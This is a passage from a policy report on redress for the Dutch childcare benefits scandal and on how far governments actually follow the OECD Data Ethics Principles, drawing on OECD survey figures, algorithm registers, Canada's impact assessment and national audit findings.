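By the end of 2025 the government had assessed the cases of almost 70,000 parents, recognised 43,753 of them as victims and spent about €6.9 billion. These figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), in which Sandra Palmen, the state secretary for redress, answers questions from the lower house. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

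The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Palmen rejects this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Part of the disagreement concerns parents whom the tax authority had accused of ignoring its letters. The surviving records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent replied. A proper evidence trail would have prevented this dispute. Palmen says that only repeating every assessment could settle the matter, and she refuses to put parents through that.

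The redress agency's own quick reviews also missed many victims. It first ran a fast check on each parent and then a full assessment, in which it recognised 14,805 parents who had failed the fast check, about a third of all victims. Because the agency offered everyone a full assessment, these parents did not have to appeal. Only 92 more had won recognition through a formal objection by March 2026, although thousands of objections were still open.

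Decisions on those objections are slow. The agency has 12 weeks to decide when a committee advises it, and may extend this by six. The committee alone takes 21 weeks on average. By the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer figures, courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. In June 2026 the Council of State, which hears appeals in these cases, concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

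By then more than 20,000 parents had claimed compensation for further damage, such as lost income, and the ministry expected about 26,000. It wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose a route run by a foundation that listens to their story before it calculates the damage. The foundation closes about 300 claims a month and needs to close at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In October Palmen wrote to parliament about ways to speed up the work and repeated that the target was at risk (*Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

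Children have had less success. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to re-examine the files of all affected families whose children the authorities took into care, but will not do so for now. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to one mother's children, after the tax authority reclaimed or withheld large sums from her over eight years. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court called the case exceptional and said its ruling did not cover all children.

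### Which duties would have caught the failure

| Duty in the fourth principle | Would it have caught the failure? |
|---|---|
| Control data inputs | Yes, for nationality; less surely for the age of a service number |
| Assess risks | Probably, but managers approved the model's privacy assessment only in March 2021 |
| Keep decisions from resting on software alone | No, because officials already examined the selected applications |
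| Match oversight to risk | Only if someone had tested the reviews |
| Provide a way to challenge | Too late, since the highest court upheld the strict rules until October 2019 |
| Explain the decision | Probably, because reviewers did not know the reasons for a score |

The duty to keep decisions from resting on software alone would have helped least, although it is the one most people would expect to help. The tax authority already had a human in the process, but no reviewer who both knew why the model had picked a family and had permission to be lenient.

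Much of the harm would have occurred even with a perfect model. The Ministerie van Financiën lists five signs that the tax authority was biased against a parent, including stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. An official can do all of these without an algorithm. More human oversight would have returned families' cases to officials who applied the same harsh rules.

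The tenth principle, on accountability, might have helped more, because it protects people who give early warnings. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, who now runs the redress operation, was a lawyer at the tax authority. She advised in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

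## Checking whether governments follow the principles

The OECD mainly checks whether governments follow the Data Ethics Principles through a survey that governments answer about themselves. The survey is a fair guide to what they have written down. Outsiders need published records of individual systems and independent audits to find out what officials actually do, and these sometimes differ greatly from the survey results.

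### What governments report

According to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), 30 of 36 member countries report policy initiatives to promote ethical data management. Of those 30, 29 have initiatives that cover integrity, but only 19 have initiatives that build ethics into decision-making, for example through procurement rules.

Telling officials to handle data with integrity costs a government almost nothing, but a procurement rule may exclude the cheapest supplier. The weak wording of the OECD's third principle may also have contributed.

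The survey offered governments eight answers, which the OECD lists in a chart. None of them covers automated decisions (principle 4) or openness towards the people whose data a government uses (principle 7). A government could therefore choose all eight even if its benefits office let software stop payments without telling anyone.

Governments reported which principles their initiatives "covered", so a government could truthfully list a principle even if its officials ignored the guidance. The initiatives didn't have to use the OECD's text, so older national guidance could qualify, such as the British data ethics framework of 2020. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the answers cover only central government, although municipalities run many of the services that poor people depend on.

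The closest earlier figure is from a 2022 survey, in which the OECD reported to its Council that 76% of respondents had such initiatives. Those 37 respondents included some non-members, while the new survey's 83% covers only members. Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland have also joined the survey since then. The share probably rose, but some of the increase may reflect changes in who answered.

The OECD also uses this survey to calculate the Digital Government Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 on how far they have implemented digital government policies. The average rose from 0.61 in the 2023 edition to 0.70 in the 2025 edition, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026). Data ethics is part of the index's "data-driven public sector" dimension, which also covers data strategies, sharing systems and data protection (OECD, 2024),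 so the score is a weak indicator of data ethics alone.

The average for that dimension rose from 0.63 to 0.74, the largest gain of the six. But its monitoring score rose only from 0.44 to 0.45, while the scores for strategy, policy tools and implementation each rose by at least 0.09. More public bodies now keep inventories of their data, but the OECD found that checks on the completeness and quality of those inventories have declined.

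Britain's score in this dimension rose from 0.60 to 0.92, one of the five highest. The index covers policies up to December 2024. Less than a year later, HMRC stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of eligible claimants because of misleading travel data. A high score is evidence that a government has strategies, standards and people in charge of data, but it can't show whether a particular department checks its data matches before acting on them.

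The OECD's figures on open data are a better test of principle 8, because anyone can look for the datasets they cover. Only 14% of countries publish senior officials' asset declarations as open data, and 9% publish those officials' declarations of interests. A declaration that is online only as a scanned document wouldn't count as open data, so these figures understate what citizens can read. Even so, they are low given that 29 governments report having a policy on integrity.

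### Controls on government AI

The survey's questions on AI partly make up for the missing answer on automated decisions. The OECD reports how many of the 36 countries had each of the following at the end of 2024:

| Arrangement | Countries |
|---|---|
| An institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector | 30 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committee | 12 |
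| Audit after deployment | 11 |
| Law or standard on algorithmic transparency | 11 |
| Citizen feedback or complaint mechanism for AI | 8 |
| Open algorithm register | 6 |

In the country tables, seventeen countries report no risk assessments, review committees or audits, while Australia, Chile, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland report all three. Only seven countries both assess risks beforehand and audit afterwards. The audits matter because a risk assessment can't show how a system performs on real cases.

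Transparency has improved slowly. In 2023, seven of 33 countries had a transparency standard or an algorithm register, compared with 11 of 36 now. Six of those 11 have a register as well as a standard or law, and the other 25 of the 36 countries have neither.

Even these numbers are probably too high. The OECD writes that 14 countries "require" risk assessments, but the underlying table covers "tools and/or requirements". Australia is one of the 14, although during the survey period it was still piloting a draft assessment with 21 volunteer agencies. The OECD counts Türkiye among the countries that audit their AI systems, yet it describes a mechanism that Türkiye "aims to establish". Denmark reports no auditing processes in one table but reports bodies that audit government AI in another.

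The survey also does not cover recent progress. In late 2025, Australia made its assessment compulsory for certain uses, and many obligations under the EU's AI Act did not yet apply when the survey period ended.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, two years before the OECD published the Data Ethics Principles, so it can't be based on them. The directive may instead have influenced the principles. It is a Treasury Board policy, and an official of the board's secretariat was among the main contributors to the OECD text.

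Before a Canadian federal department deploys an automated decision system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four impact levels. Software may make the decision alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. These levels give officials a scale that the OECD's fourth principle lacks, and a claimant can find the system's level in the published results.

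The weakness is that departments score themselves. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can take 15% off its impact score. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example gave its risk model an impact score of 55%, just inside the third level. The deduction would lower the model to the second level, and the office would no longer need a person to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but an outsider reading the published answers can't easily tell whether they do. In the OECD survey, Canada reported neither audits after deployment nor internal review committees, either of which might have caught an overly favourable answer.

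### The Dutch algorithm register

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, more than a year after the Data Ethics Principles came out. The interior ministry, which had led the OECD's thematic group, is also responsible for the register. The childcare benefits scandal is a more obvious reason for the register than the principles, though the ministry's work on the principles may well have informed it.

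The register contains more than 1,300 algorithms, according to the OECD. Organisations that use the algorithms write the entries themselves, and each entry describes an algorithm's purpose and gives a point of contact. The government also publishes the register's source code. Someone who receives housing benefit could learn from the register that the benefits office uses a risk model and whom to ask about it, but not whether the model had flagged her.

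The main weakness of an open register of algorithms is that it can be incomplete. Only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to report their uses of AI to a central list. Ten other countries have lists to which agencies contribute voluntarily, and the OECD questions how complete open registers can be when reporting is voluntary. Someone who finds no entry for a benefits office can't conclude that the office uses no algorithms.

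### Britain's framework and transparency standard

Britain has separate instruments for guiding officials and informing the public. Its data ethics framework helps officials think through the ethics of a project. The 2020 edition predates the Data Ethics Principles, which had a British official among their main contributors. The government has since revised the framework, renamed it the Data and AI Ethics Framework, and added a self-assessment tool for identifying impacts. The public can read the questions officials are supposed to ask, but can see the answers only if a department chooses to publish them.

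The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is more useful to people checking whether the government follows the principles. The government first published it in November 2021, a few months after the Data Ethics Principles. Under the standard, public bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that affects decisions about the public, stating who is responsible for it, what it does, its risks and how the body reduces them. The OECD counts 131 records.

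The Dutch register is therefore about ten times as long as the British one, but Dutch municipalities contribute entries and the two countries have different rules on what to list. To judge each government's openness from these counts, someone would first have to work out how many algorithms each register should include.

### What independent audits found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, came close to checking whether a government follows the principles. It asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and published the results in October 2024. They listed 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Because the organisations reported their own systems, the true total may well be higher.

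These findings fall within the period of the OECD survey, in which the Netherlands reported risk assessments, review committees, audits, a transparency standard and a register. The two accounts can both be true, because the Dutch government had all these tools but most of its AI systems were missing from the register. This is a reason for caution when using the OECD's figures, especially for countries where no auditor has checked.

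The Court of Audit had also examined nine algorithms in detail in 2022, using its own audit framework, which covers governance, data and models, privacy, security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems ranging from weak control over the algorithm's performance to risks of bias and unauthorised access. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, but unlike a survey of policies, the audit tested working systems.

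In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported on AI in government in March 2025. It found that only 33 transparency records had been published by January 2025, although the government had announced in February 2024 that the standard for these records would be mandatory for central departments. The committee also warned that old computer systems and poor data were holding back the use of AI. About 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024.

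The increase from 33 records to 131 suggests that departments have since taken the requirement more seriously. The committee's criticism probably helped, though departments were already preparing some of the records. Nobody has published a reliable total of the tools that should have a record, so 131 could be a small share of that total.

Only seven of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey said that their national audit office audits AI in government, and four reported internal audits by the bodies that oversee government AI. Britain is not among the seven, although its National Audit Office published a report on the government's use of AI in March 2024, so the survey can evidently understate oversight as well as overstate it.

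None of these auditors measured governments against the Data Ethics Principles themselves, but the evidence they used would also help check most of the ten. Someone checking a single department could request the written purpose of a project, a risk assessment dated before the launch, the data clauses in the supplier's contract, and the number of flagged cases that turned out to be correct. If the department doesn't have that number, it has probably not done the audits that principle 10 describes.

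### The charge of ethics washing

The risk of ethics washing came up at the OECD's 2021 webinar. Critics of non-binding principles go further, arguing that they can do harm because a government that publishes them can claim to have dealt with the problem and put off binding rules. The OECD's index may encourage this, since a government can raise its score by adopting a policy whether or not officials follow it.

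The survey offers some support for this charge, as governments seem far more willing to advise their officials than to check on them. Thirty countries have a body that oversees or advises on AI in government. These bodies write guidelines or codes of conduct in 27 of those countries but enforce regulation in only 16. For generative AI, 27 countries have ethical guidelines, while seven have an accountability framework for misuse or errors.

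The usual reply is that guidance can do things that law can't. Bitar, Rivera and Domagala argue that data ethics frameworks give governments a chance to design data policies more inclusively and build consensus. Their argument is plausible, but consensus among officials doesn't help a claimant whose payment has stopped, and Bitar and Domagala helped write the Data Ethics Principles.

A more convincing argument is that principles can become conditions for funding, contracts and approval. Australia tested its impact assessment against its own ethics principles before making the assessment compulsory for certain uses. Britain made a voluntary transparency standard mandatory, and a parliamentary committee then counted the records published under it. Even a non-binding text can be a useful start, because an auditor can hardly criticise a department for ignoring an unwritten rule.

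However, neither country was enforcing the OECD's text. Their experience shows that this kind of document can lead to firm rules, but it doesn't show that the Data Ethics Principles have done so. Contracts are a particularly weak point. Only 21 of the 36 governments offer central support for buying AI, and a small agency without it is unlikely to negotiate audit rights with a large supplier.

Evidence against the charge is most likely to come from the 19 governments that report building ethics into their decisions. If the principles affect those decisions at all, some of these governments should be able to name a project they refused to fund, a contract they changed or a system they switched off as a result.
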